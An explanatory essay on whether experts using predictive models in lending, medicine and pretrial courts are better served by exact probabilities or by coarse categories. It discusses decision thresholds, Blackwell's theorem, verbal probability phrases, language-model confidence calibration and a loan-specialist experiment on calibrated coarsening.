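# Precise values or broad categories: how much detail to show experts who use a model's predictions

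## What a model computes and what an expert sees

Predictive models estimate things that nobody can observe yet, or that take time and money to observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, or how far a patient's gums have receded. In much of lending, medicine and criminal justice, a loan officer, surgeon or judge reads the estimate along with the rest of the file and then decides. The software's designer therefore has to choose how much of the estimate that person sees. The software can show an exact value (63%), a broad category ("medium"), a recommended action ("approve") or nothing. These options differ in granularity, meaning how finely the output distinguishes one case from another.

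The question of what to show an expert arises only when a person makes the final decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) note in *Calibrated Coarsening* that lenders now process many credit card and car loan applications with hardly any human review. Mortgage applications still go to a person, partly because the lender is liable for a bad decision, and several rules, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight.

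### One loan, from file to decision

For an experiment with professional loan specialists, Dreyfuss and Hoong trained a model on 300,000 past applicants to Home Credit, a multinational lender, whose repayment records they knew. The model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each application. The score alone only ranks applicants. Someone who scores 70 is more likely to repay than someone who scores 60, but how much more likely is unknown. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore converted the score into a probability that the applicant will repay on time, taking into account the share of all applicants who do (66% in their data).

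Suppose the result for a fictional loan applicant is 63%. (The figures that follow about this loan are also fictional.) A designer decides how the screen presents that number. The loan officer has also read the application, which lists the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's income and time in the current job, and credit scores from outside agencies. The officer then approves or declines the loan.

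A model is calibrated when the probabilities it derives from its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 63 in 100 of the applicants given 63% repay on time. A model can rank people very well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a woman at very high risk of cancer would then appear to need only minor surgery. Showing an expert the exact probability is therefore of little use unless somebody has checked the model's calibration.

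Even a well calibrated 63% does not tell the officer what to do. That depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose the lender gains G on a loan that the borrower repays on time and loses L on one that the borrower does not. With a repayment probability p, approving brings in pG − (1 − p)L on average and declining brings in nothing, so approval is the better choice when

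p > L / (G + L).

If a lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, it should lend when the probability of repayment is above 50%. If a bad loan costs one and a half times what a good one earns, the threshold is 60%, and if it costs four times as much, 80%. An applicant whose probability of repayment is between 60% and 80% should therefore get a loan from the first two lenders but not from the third.

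Medicine works the same way, but clinicians agree less about how much harm each kind of error does. For ADNEX, the usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries consider thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per malignant tumour) to 40% (three for every two) reasonable. Two surgeons who completely trust a 20% estimate can therefore make opposite choices without either misreading it.

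A cut-off is the value at which one band of a display ends and the next begins. A designer who labels everything from 40% to 70% as "medium" has placed cut-offs at 40% and 70%. People often use "cut-off" and "decision threshold" interchangeably, but a cut-off is a feature of the display, and it matches the threshold for the user's decision only if the designer knows the user's costs and builds the bands around them. For a lender whose threshold is 60%, "medium" covers applicants on both sides of it.

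The officer may also have private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the model lacks. An applicant who brings a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month is a safer prospect than the 63% implies, if the model was given only the old salary. The amount of private information varies a lot between settings. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had none, because the model had access to everything they could see.

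### The same estimate in seven formats

The table follows the 63% applicant and a weaker one, at 51%, through the main formats. The lender's decision threshold is 60%.

| Format | Applicant at 63% | Applicant at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 63% | 51% |
| Value with a range | 63% (55% to 71%) | 51% (38% to 64%) |
| Three bands, cut-offs at 40% and 70% | Medium | Medium |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 50% | Yes, above 50% | Yes, above 50% |
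| Recommended action | Approve | Decline |
| Prediction set, right nine times in ten | On time or late | On time, late or default |
| Nothing | The file alone | The file alone |

The bands and the yes or no are both examples of coarsening, which means replacing exact values with a few broad categories before the expert sees them. An officer can work out from 63% that the band is "medium", but cannot recover 63% from "medium" or use it to tell the two applicants in this table apart.

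The recommendation does separate the two applicants, and is as short as the yes or no, because it takes into account the lender's costs, which the other formats leave out. Formats that give only the prediction are assistive, and those that recommend an action, with or without the prediction, are directive. A lender with a threshold of 50% would have to change the recommendation for the weaker applicant but could keep the exact value.

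Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe the range as a measure of the model's stability, meaning how far the estimate would have moved if the developers had trained the model on a different sample of the same size from the same population. It is easy to mistake the range for a statement about the applicant's own luck. Their example is CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, which gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for the same injury, gives a single figure, as do most clinical models. Narrowing the range would not reveal what will happen to the patient. If a model puts the five-year risk of death at 30%, about 30 of 100 such patients will die in that time, and even a perfectly stable model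 would not identify which.

How wide a range is tolerable depends on the decision threshold. Doctors commonly consider statins when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. For that decision, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* treats a range of 30% to 95% as possibly acceptable, because every value in it supports treatment, and a narrower range of 5% to 30% as possibly too wide, because it includes 10%. Both ranges in the table include the lender's 60% threshold, so a different training sample could have reversed either recommendation. An expert who saw only "approve" or "decline" could not tell this.

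A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated frequency, here 90% of the time. It isn't much use with only two possible outcomes, so the table divides applicants who fail to repay on time into late payers and defaulters. Suppose the model gives the stronger applicant a 63% chance of repaying on time, 29% of repaying late and 8% of defaulting. The first two add up to 92%, which is above 90%, so the list leaves out default. The weaker applicant's figures are 51%, 27% and 22%. No two of these add up to 90%, so the list includes all three outcomes, and its greater length shows that the model can rule out less.

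### Probabilities and quantities

The output discussed so far is a predicted probability, the model's estimate of how likely it is that an event will happen or a condition is present. Other models predict a measurable quantity, such as a size, a dose or a remaining lifetime. An expert can check these two kinds of output in quite different ways, although "63%" and "14 mm" look equally precise on a screen.

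If software measures a tumour at 14 mm, a radiologist can check the figure on the scan, and a pathologist can measure the tumour again after surgery. Either check can show how many millimetres the software was off in that one case. A loan officer with one application cannot check the applicant's 63% chance of repayment this way. If the applicant defaults, the estimate may still have been right, since it implies that 37 in 100 such applicants will default. Only a large group of similar cases can show that it was wrong.

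3Shape's *Editing AI-Results and Understanding AI Confidence Levels* (2025) reports both kinds of test for the company's program that analyses scans of teeth. For surface decay, which is either present or absent, it gives rates over many cases: the program finds 82% of true cases and correctly clears 85% of healthy ones. For gum recession, which is a length, it gives a range, −0.28 mm to +1.79 mm, that should contain about 95% of the differences between the program's measurements and reference measurements. The middle of that range is roughly 0.75 mm above zero, so the program errs mostly in one direction. A dentist with a measuring probe could notice this bias within a modest number of patients.

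The distinction between quantities and probabilities is not perfectly clear. A remaining lifetime is a quantity, but nobody can measure it on the day of the decision, so for the expert's purposes it is more like a probability.

An expert who cannot check a probability directly can still check what went into it. To validate an output meaningfully, the expert must compare it with other evidence and have the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. For example, Fannie Mae, the US company that buys mortgages from lenders, assesses loan applications with an automated system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to look for damaging or contradictory information outside the data that DU analysed. If the credit report lists a foreclosure that DU's messages do not mention, the lender must find out whether the loan still meets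 the guidelines, and may reach a different decision from the one DU recommended.

This kind of checking takes time, so too much detail on the screen can do harm. A display that is only tedious to read does not cause information overload, which occurs when extra information makes a person's decisions worse because it exceeds what they can process in the time they have. For example, a dentist might have a few minutes per patient and software that marks thirty faint possibilities on one X-ray. If the dentist works through them and misses the one cavity that needs treatment, the extra marks have made the decision worse.

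### Coarse displays already in use

Designers have been grouping model outputs into broad categories for years, usually by rule of thumb. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when a judge decides on what conditions to release a defendant before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), explains that the PSA assigns points for nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record, with a separate total for each of three outcomes. It converts the totals for missing a court date and for a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, and the total for a new violent arrest into a flag that is either present or absent. According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the totals run up to 7 points for missed court dates and up to 13 for new arrests, so the conversion loses much more detail for new arrests.

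A judge using the PSA sees more than a bare number. Each jurisdiction must write its own table matching scores to release conditions, which makes an assistive format somewhat more directive, though the judge keeps the final decision. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also obliges courts to print the defendant's result on each of the nine factors next to the scores. A judge or defence lawyer can therefore spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else, which the score alone would not reveal.

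Mortgage systems are coarser still. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe their answers as three categories, along the lines of "Approve", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Fannie Mae's guide has four: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. These labels combine credit risk with whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan. A loan marked "Approve/Ineligible" has passed the credit risk assessment but failed the company's purchase criteria, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023). A loan marked "Refer with Caution" has failed on risk. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) tells the lender to recheck the data and look for extenuating circumstances, after which an underwriter may still assess the loan by hand. So the only thing a lender learns about the credit risk of a loan within DU's scope is whether it passed.

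In dentistry, Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the VideaAI platform shows disease risk in three colour bands instead of raw probabilities. But clearance papers from the FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, describe a simpler output for the company's Videa Dental AI, in which each finding is either present or absent. For decay and for one sign of infection at the root, the dentist can choose between a cut-off that misses less and one that raises fewer false alarms. A different product does use three colours. Morris, in *Using the detection confidence slider with Dentally Vision AI*, explains that red marks low confidence in a finding, orange medium and green high, and that a slider lets the dentist choose which findings to see. The colours describe the software's certainty, not the patient's health, so an obvious cavity appears in green, which someone used to traffic lights could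 mistake for a sign of health.

### Four views, and where they part

Some hold that experts should see the exact value because a category can only remove information. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that no coarser display does better for a reader who combines evidence correctly. Defenders of categories reply that real readers often combine it badly and that well-placed cut-offs can bring them closer to the right decision, as happened with the loan specialists in that experiment. A third group would show the recommended action, or show nothing unless the output has been shown to improve the decision. Others think that no format is best in general and that the designer should choose one for each decision, based on what the expert knows and how serious the errors would be.

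Much of the disagreement is about how much information relevant to a particular decision is lost when a prediction is shown as a category. People also disagree about whether experts use the extra precision when they have it, and whether someone with a real workload can check each output or will in practice accept whatever appears on the screen. Because categories need cutoffs, there is also disagreement about who should set them and who is responsible for cases that fall on the wrong side.

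## The case for showing the exact value

A loan officer who sees an exact value, such as 63%, can always ignore it and make the decision they would have made from the label "medium". An officer who reasons correctly therefore does at least as well on average with the number, and does better whenever two values in the same band call for different decisions.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1951. Suppose a designer makes one signal from another without using any more information about the facts, for example by turning 63% into "medium" or adding random noise to it. Anyone who chooses the action with the best expected result will then do at least as well with the original signal as with the new one, whatever the decision and whatever that person values. Blackwell also proved that if one signal is at least as good as another for every such person and every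 decision, the second can be derived from the first.

Blackwell's result does not rank every pair of displays. A reader cannot derive a yes or no with a cut-off at 50% from three bands with cut-offs at 40% and 70%, or the bands from the yes or no. A lender whose decision threshold is 50% is better off with the yes or no, and one whose threshold is 70% is better off with the bands. Designers who choose categories therefore have to argue about where to put the cut-offs. The exact value is at least as good as either display for both lenders. Blackwell's result does not establish how much better it is, and it may be no better if every value in a band calls for the same decision.

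### Where the threshold comes from

Whether a band hides anything important depends on where the decision threshold falls. The lender's formula also works for doctors. The harm H of treating a patient who does not have the disease takes the place of the loss on a bad loan, and the benefit B of treating one who does, compared with leaving the disease untreated, takes the place of the gain on a good one. With a probability of disease p, treatment is worth giving when

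p > H / (H + B).

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so doctors can measure the two in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the threshold formula to ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours. They put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer and 15% if doctors find and treat it, a difference of 80 percentage points. Surgery on a benign tumour has a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, somewhat lower than the 10% usually used for this model.

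If a missed cancer were treated as no worse than an unnecessary operation, the best threshold in the same data would be 31%, which gives the fewest errors. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would reduce the share of benign tumours the model flags from 39% to 15%, but would increase the share of cancers it misses from 2% to 12%.

The ratio of harm to benefit also changes from case to case. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) points out that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. The ratio can also differ between patients who face the same decision. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of statins. Doctors may advise people with liver disease not to take them unless their cardiovascular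 risk is higher than usual. Some healthy patients would also rather wait until their risk is much higher, because they feel differently about taking a drug for years.

One score is also often used for several decisions. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that a doctor might use QRISK, a cardiovascular risk calculator, to decide whether to give lifestyle advice, refer the patient to a programme for quitting smoking, prescribe statins or blood pressure drugs, or schedule more frequent check-ups. Each of these decisions has its own threshold. In *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness* (2025), four surgeons settled on three thresholds (10%, 15% and 25%) for a model that predicts a single outcome, shoulder stiffness after surgery.

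Thresholds also change. Wynants and colleagues note that two American heart associations lowered the threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a later guideline from a US government task force raised it. A doctor who sees a risk of 8% can apply either guideline, but one who sees only "low" has to rely on the threshold set when the software was last updated.

### Two patients under one label

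Some medical models already sort patients into bands. *Prediction of Surgical Intervention in Acute Knee Trauma* (2026) divides people with knee injuries into low risk (under 10%), intermediate risk (10% to 29%) and high risk (30% or more) of needing surgery, and presents its cut-offs as exploratory. Suppose a clinic used similar bands to decide whom to refer to a surgeon, and that the benefit of referring a patient who needed surgery was four times the harm, in cost and delay, of referring one who did not. (This ratio and the patients below are fictional.) The formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which is in the middle of the intermediate band.

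A patient at 12% should stay with the clinic and a patient at 28% should see the surgeon, but the screen shows "medium" for both. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and each unnecessary referral counts as one unit of harm and each necessary one as four units of benefit. A doctor who sees the exact values refers only the second group, of whom 28 need surgery and 72 do not, for a net benefit of 28 × 4 − 72, or 40 units. A doctor who sees only "medium" has to refer all 200 or none. Referring all of them helps 40 patients and burdens 160, for a net benefit of 40 × 4 − 160, which is zero. Referring none also gives zero, so for these patients the label removes all of the model's value.

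This example is close to the worst case for showing a band, because the clinic's threshold equals the average risk in the band. If the threshold were 10% or 30%, every patient in the band would need the same decision, so the label would be as useful as the exact value for making it.

Choosing the cut-offs well is less likely to avoid the problem when the doctor has information that the model lacks. Suppose the doctor examines the knee and notices a sign that the model was never given, and that is twice as common among patients who need surgery as among those who do not. The sign doubles the odds, which are the probability that the patient needs surgery divided by the probability that the patient does not. At 12%, the odds are 12 to 88. Doubling them gives 24 to 88, which is a probability of about 21%. The table gives the results for both patients, and for a doctor who knows only that the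 average risk in the band is 20%. It also includes a weaker sign that multiplies the odds by one and a half.

| What the doctor sees | Before the examination | After the weaker sign | After the stronger sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| 28% | 28% | 37% | 44% |
| "Medium" (20% on average) | 20% | 27% | 33% |

The doctor's estimate of 33% is the best anyone can make from the label, but it is about 12 points too high for one patient and 10 too low for the other. With the stronger sign, the doctor rightly refers both patients, because both are now above 20%. With the weaker sign, the doctor who sees only the label again refers both, although the first patient, at 17%, should stay with the clinic.

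A designer could fix the original problem by moving a cut-off to 20%. But when doctors have evidence of their own, the model estimate at which they should refer varies by patient. It falls to about 11% with the stronger sign and would rise above 20% with a reassuring one. No fixed set of bands can have a cut-off at all of these points.

### The statisticians' objection to cut-offs

Statisticians' best-known objection to categories is about research data. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) criticise the common practice of splitting a measurement into "high" and "low" before analysing it. Splitting at the median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. In one model of how a liver disease progresses, keeping bilirubin, a blood measurement, continuous explained 31% more of the variation between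 patients than splitting it did.

These figures come from analyses of many patients at once, so they are weak evidence about a doctor reading one result. Altman and Royston themselves accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in clinical practice, and that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. But their point about the edges of categories also applies to displays. Categories make two people just either side of a cut-off look very different when they are almost the same, and hide the difference between two people at opposite ends of one category.

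Wynants and colleagues apply the point to a model's output. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer might fall below the threshold and be labelled "low-risk", although about 30 in 100 women like her have cancer. Her doctor might well manage her case differently after seeing the number. They add that broad groups are least suitable for models that separate patients poorly, because the predicted risks of people with and without the condition overlap a great deal. Such a model can still be useful to a couple who are having trouble conceiving, since they need their chance of pregnancy as a number to plan with and have no use for somebody else's cut-off.

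Some evidence suggests that acting on cut-offs harms patients. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for this harm in hospital death rates. A patient's underlying risk should rise smoothly as a blood measurement gets worse, so a sudden change at a round number suggests that doctors start treating at that number. In one hospital's intensive care records, the risk of death peaked when creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, reached 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in two standard scoring systems. Above that level the risk fell, and more patients received a treatment that takes over the work of the kidneys. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that some patients with lower levels might also have benefited from this treatment.

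This is an inference from the shape of a curve, and other differences between the patients could explain part of it. It also complicates the case for showing the exact value, because the doctors could presumably read a creatinine level of 3.4 or 3.6 in the patient's lab results, and many still seem to have based treatment on the round number.

### What "likely" means

Most bands have names, and people understand the names differently. Sherman Kent describes how the CIA discovered this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, its estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent thought they were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to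 the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's solution was a table that gave each of five phrases a number and a margin, so that "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He and a colleague had started with eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them anyway. The episode supports putting numbers on categories more than it supports abandoning categories. Kent's estimators also had no model that could compute a value as exact as 63%.

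Later research found the same kind of disagreement. A CIA survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed about "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed about much else. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A patient might therefore read "unlikely" as a greater chance of a stroke than of a rash, even if the designer used the same cut-off for both.

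Publishing definitions does not solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines each of its probability phrases as a range, and "very likely" means more than 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), tested how people in 24 countries understood these phrases. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from the panel's reports and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even though they had its table of definitions. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

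Other participants saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers were closer to the official meanings and varied less, and the share of correct answers doubled for the most extreme phrases. Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range next to the phrase. He also recommends moving the cut-offs to match how people already understand the words, which would raise the share of correct readings from 26% to around 40%.

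The participants were members of the public, but Kent's colleagues were experts and did no better. A risk display should therefore never show a band as a word alone. Adding the range, as in "Medium (10% to 30%)", removes most of the ambiguity, although it still does not distinguish a patient at 12% from one at 28%.

### Words and numbers from language models

A language model can express its confidence in words or numbers, so researchers can compare the two within one system. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven phrases. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. For example, the models put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at 37%. If a model tells a patient that side effects are "unlikely", the patient will therefore tend to assume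 a lower risk than the model estimated.

Petridis and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses by translating a number into words, even before a human reads them. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 6.6 points away. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. Newer models may well lose less, since larger models generally did better in this test.

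Numbers are not automatically more reliable, however. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability that the model assigned internally to its answer was the best calibrated, followed by how consistently it gave the same answer, its confidence in words, and finally the number it wrote when stating its confidence. A written "80%" is generated text, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such statements may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

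People who favour exact values can accept this finding, because they argue for showing a calibrated probability, not just any number a model writes. Training may also narrow the gap. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to output numbers matched its own underlying confidence slightly better than models trained to use words. Part of that advantage may come from the scoring, which required converting the words into numbers. An expert given words would have to do the same conversion to rank forty cases by the model's confidence.

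### What maintenance workers valued

Researchers rarely ask experts which kind of output they prefer. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*. They built three systems that predict how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails, using simulated sensor data from NASA. The first estimated the remaining life directly. The second sorted the engine into one of several health states, then used rules to convert that state into a remaining life. The third looked for earlier engines that had worn out in a similar way.

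People with experience in industrial maintenance or engineering compared the importance of three criteria, giving performance a weight of 0.61, effort 0.21 and transparency 0.18. Heinrich and colleagues combined these weights with measurements of each system. The direct estimate scored 0.36, the comparison with earlier engines 0.34 and the system based on health states 0.30.

This is weak support for showing exact values. The participants never chose between a number and a category, because all three systems predicted remaining life and the scores came from a calculation. The gap between the top two is small, and the paper gives the number of participants as 83 in one place and 120 in another. The participants also ranked the charts from the system with health states as the clearest.

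The system that predicted a number directly had a typical error of 13.5 flights, compared with 21.2 for the one that sorted engines into a few health states and then converted those states back to a number. The extra step probably accounts for some of the difference, but the two systems also used different algorithms.

### Readers who do not reason correctly

The main objection to showing the exact value is that Blackwell's result applies only to someone who combines the number with other evidence correctly and then acts on the right threshold, and real experts often do neither. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (2010) cites evidence that doctors misjudge individual patients' risks, that they do not use thresholds when making decisions, and that the thresholds they think they use differ from the ones their treatment choices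 imply. The proof that extra detail cannot hurt does not apply to readers who would misuse it. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, well-placed bands did bring loan specialists closer to the right decisions.

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) asked 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, whether they would treat patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia, and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. More participants chose to treat when the benefit was larger relative to the harm, as the threshold formula predicts. But a model that combined the formula with intuition and the regret they expected to feel after a mistake predicted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the instructions had stated the probability above which treatment was justified.

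Defenders of the exact value reply that the solution is to train readers and improve the display. Training can help a reader who misunderstands 28%, but it can't help one who sees only "medium" recover that number. Bands that correct a typical reader's errors may also mislead an unusually good reader, or anyone for whom the consequences of a wrong decision differ from those the designer had in mind. A screen can also show the band next to the number. This loses none of the information that Blackwell's argument is about, because the reader still has the number.

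The evidence for improving the display is fairly good. In the IPCC experiment, printing numbers beside the words improved people's understanding without any training. Wynants and colleagues suggest comparing a patient's own risk with the threshold in the guideline, which would let a doctor see at once whether 12% is just below or well below it. A designer could also write "30 in 100 women like this one have cancer" instead of leaving the doctor to interpret 30%.

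The case for training is less certain. The physicians in Djulbegovic and colleagues' experiment departed from the right rule even though they had been told it, but they had received only a sentence of instruction. Practice with feedback might help much more, particularly for experts who handle many similar cases and learn how each one turned out. But a loan officer may wait years to learn the outcome, and a surgeon who decides not to operate may never learn it.

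Even a well-trained reader needs time to think about the number, and Blackwell's result doesn't account for that time. Wynants and colleagues accept that this matters in emergency medicine, where doctors have to act at once and can decide more easily when each risk group has a recommended treatment.

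## The case for showing a category

Dreyfuss and Hoong doubt that training can correct the mistakes people make when they combine an exact value with other evidence. They read the research as showing that training does little unless it is as extensive as a statistics course, and that even then people improve only at the kind of problem they practised. They propose showing categories instead, with cut-offs the designer chooses to offset these mistakes, and call this calibrated coarsening. The expert still makes the final decision and is never shown anything false.

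### How a vaguer message can improve a decision

One common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A fictional lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, so its decision threshold is 50%. Half of its applicants repay on time. An officer estimates from an application that the chance of repayment is 30%. The model, which used the same application and a lot of other data, gives 60%. That estimate already accounts for everything the officer knows, so it is the best one available and the officer should approve the loan.

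An officer who treats the model as an independent second opinion will instead combine the two figures. Multiplying the officer's odds of 30 to 70 by the model's odds of 60 to 40 gives 1,800 to 2,800, or a probability of about 39%, so the officer declines. This officer would approve only if the model's estimate were 70% or more. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that it can lead people to make worse decisions with an informative AI signal than without one.

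Now suppose the screen shows only "yes" or "no" for whether the estimate is above 50%. If the model's estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those above 50% average 75% and those below average 25%. After a "yes", the officer combines 30% with 75%, gets 56% and approves. After a "no", the officer combines 30% with 25%, gets about 13% and declines. Both decisions are correct. With the exact value, the officer rightly approved applicants with estimates above 70% but wrongly declined those between 50% and 70%. A "yes" covers both groups, so the officer can't single out the applicants they would have misjudged.

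The table repeats the calculation for officers with other first impressions of an applicant.

| Officer's own estimate | Model estimates misjudged with the exact value | Model estimates misjudged with a yes or no at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% to 80% | 50% to 100% |
| 30% | 50% to 70% | None |
| 50% | None | None |
| 70% | 30% to 50% | None |
| 80% | 20% to 50% | 0% to 50% |

A yes-or-no answer corrects officers with moderate impressions but makes things worse for those with strong ones. If an officer's initial estimate is 20%, a "yes" raises it to only 43%, so the officer declines everybody, including an applicant at 90% whom the officer would have approved after seeing the exact value.

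A designer who knew the officer's impression of each applicant could avoid this by moving the cut-off. For the officer at 20%, a cut-off just above 60% is enough, because the estimates above it average just over 80%. The officer would still wrongly decline applicants between 50% and 60%, but if shown the exact value, would wrongly decline those between 50% and 80%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove more generally that, for decisions with two options, some yes-or-no signal does better than the exact value if the reader's beliefs are wrong and the designer knows the reader's own evidence.

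The proof rests on two weak assumptions about how people think. The first is that a higher score never makes the reader less favourable to the applicant. The second is that the reader's belief after seeing a band is an average of the beliefs they would have held after seeing each value in it, though not necessarily the right average. The designer does not need to know which mistake the reader is making, so the result covers an officer who distrusts software as well as one who counts evidence twice.

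### Where the best cut-off lies

A lender cannot normally know what each officer thinks of each applicant, so it needs one cut-off for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is usually close to their "AI-only boundary", the point at which someone who knew only the model's estimate should start approving. This boundary is the lender's decision threshold, so the fictional lender above should place its cut-off at 50%.

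Suppose the lender with equal gains and losses raises its cut-off from 50% to 52%. The signal for applicants in between changes from "yes" to "no", which hardly matters because approving and declining them are about equally good on average. The move also makes every "yes" slightly stronger evidence and every "no" slightly weaker, which may lead some officers to start or stop following the signal. If few officers are that close to changing their minds, this hardly matters either, and the lender has little reason to move the cut-off.

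That few officers would react to such a small move is plausible, since hardly anyone treats 50% and 52% differently. The applications on which officers follow the signal must also be typical. If officers had private information and followed the signal mainly when an application looked weak, the model's 50% would overstate those applicants' chances, and the cut-off should be higher. The problem largely disappears if officers overrule the signal about as often for applications that look excellent as for ones that look terrible, and it cannot arise if they have no private information. Formally, if both conditions hold up to a small error ε, the best cut-off t* and the AI-only boundary t̂ satisfy

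|t* − t̂| ≤ Cε,

where C is a constant. Dreyfuss and Hoong also assume that results get steadily worse as the cut-off moves away from the best one, which rules out cases where it would be better to show nothing.

This result compares cut-offs only with one another. Even the best single cut-off could do worse than the exact value, because losses in the top and bottom rows of the table could outweigh the gains in between. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat whether it does better as a question for an experiment.

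### The experiment with loan specialists

In October and November 2024, 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience, took part online. After ten practice cases, each judged 50 real applications, ten in each of five randomly ordered conditions. In one condition they saw only the application. In another they also saw the model's exact score, and in the other three they saw the application and whether the score was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70. They earned ten cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or declined one that the borrower had not. Either kind of error meant losing the same ten cents, so the best cut-off, according to the theory, was 50.

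| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions | Shortfall for the same application |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, cut-off at 50 | 73.8% | (baseline) |
| Exact score | 69.8% | 2.9 points |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 30 | 68.8% | 4.0 points |
| Nothing | 67.8% | 5.7 points |
| Yes or no, cut-off at 70 | 66.6% | 5.8 points |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model perfectly would have been right 82% of the time. The cut-off at 50 closed about a third of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the exact score and that 82%. With the cut-offs at 30 and 70, the specialists were about as accurate as with no help, so a badly placed cut-off lost almost all the accuracy the model could have added. The exact score improved accuracy by only two points over no help, a difference that could be due to chance.

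By chance, some conditions contained easier applications than others. The last column corrects for this by comparing decisions on the same application, which reduces the advantage over the exact score from 4.0 points to 2.9. The margin of error is wide, from almost zero to more than 5 points. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two-thirds of the total, the corrected advantage was 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. The original registration by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2024), in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, was for 300 participants, twice as many as took part. The evidence that a well-placed cut-off beats no help is much stronger than the evidence that it beats the exact score.

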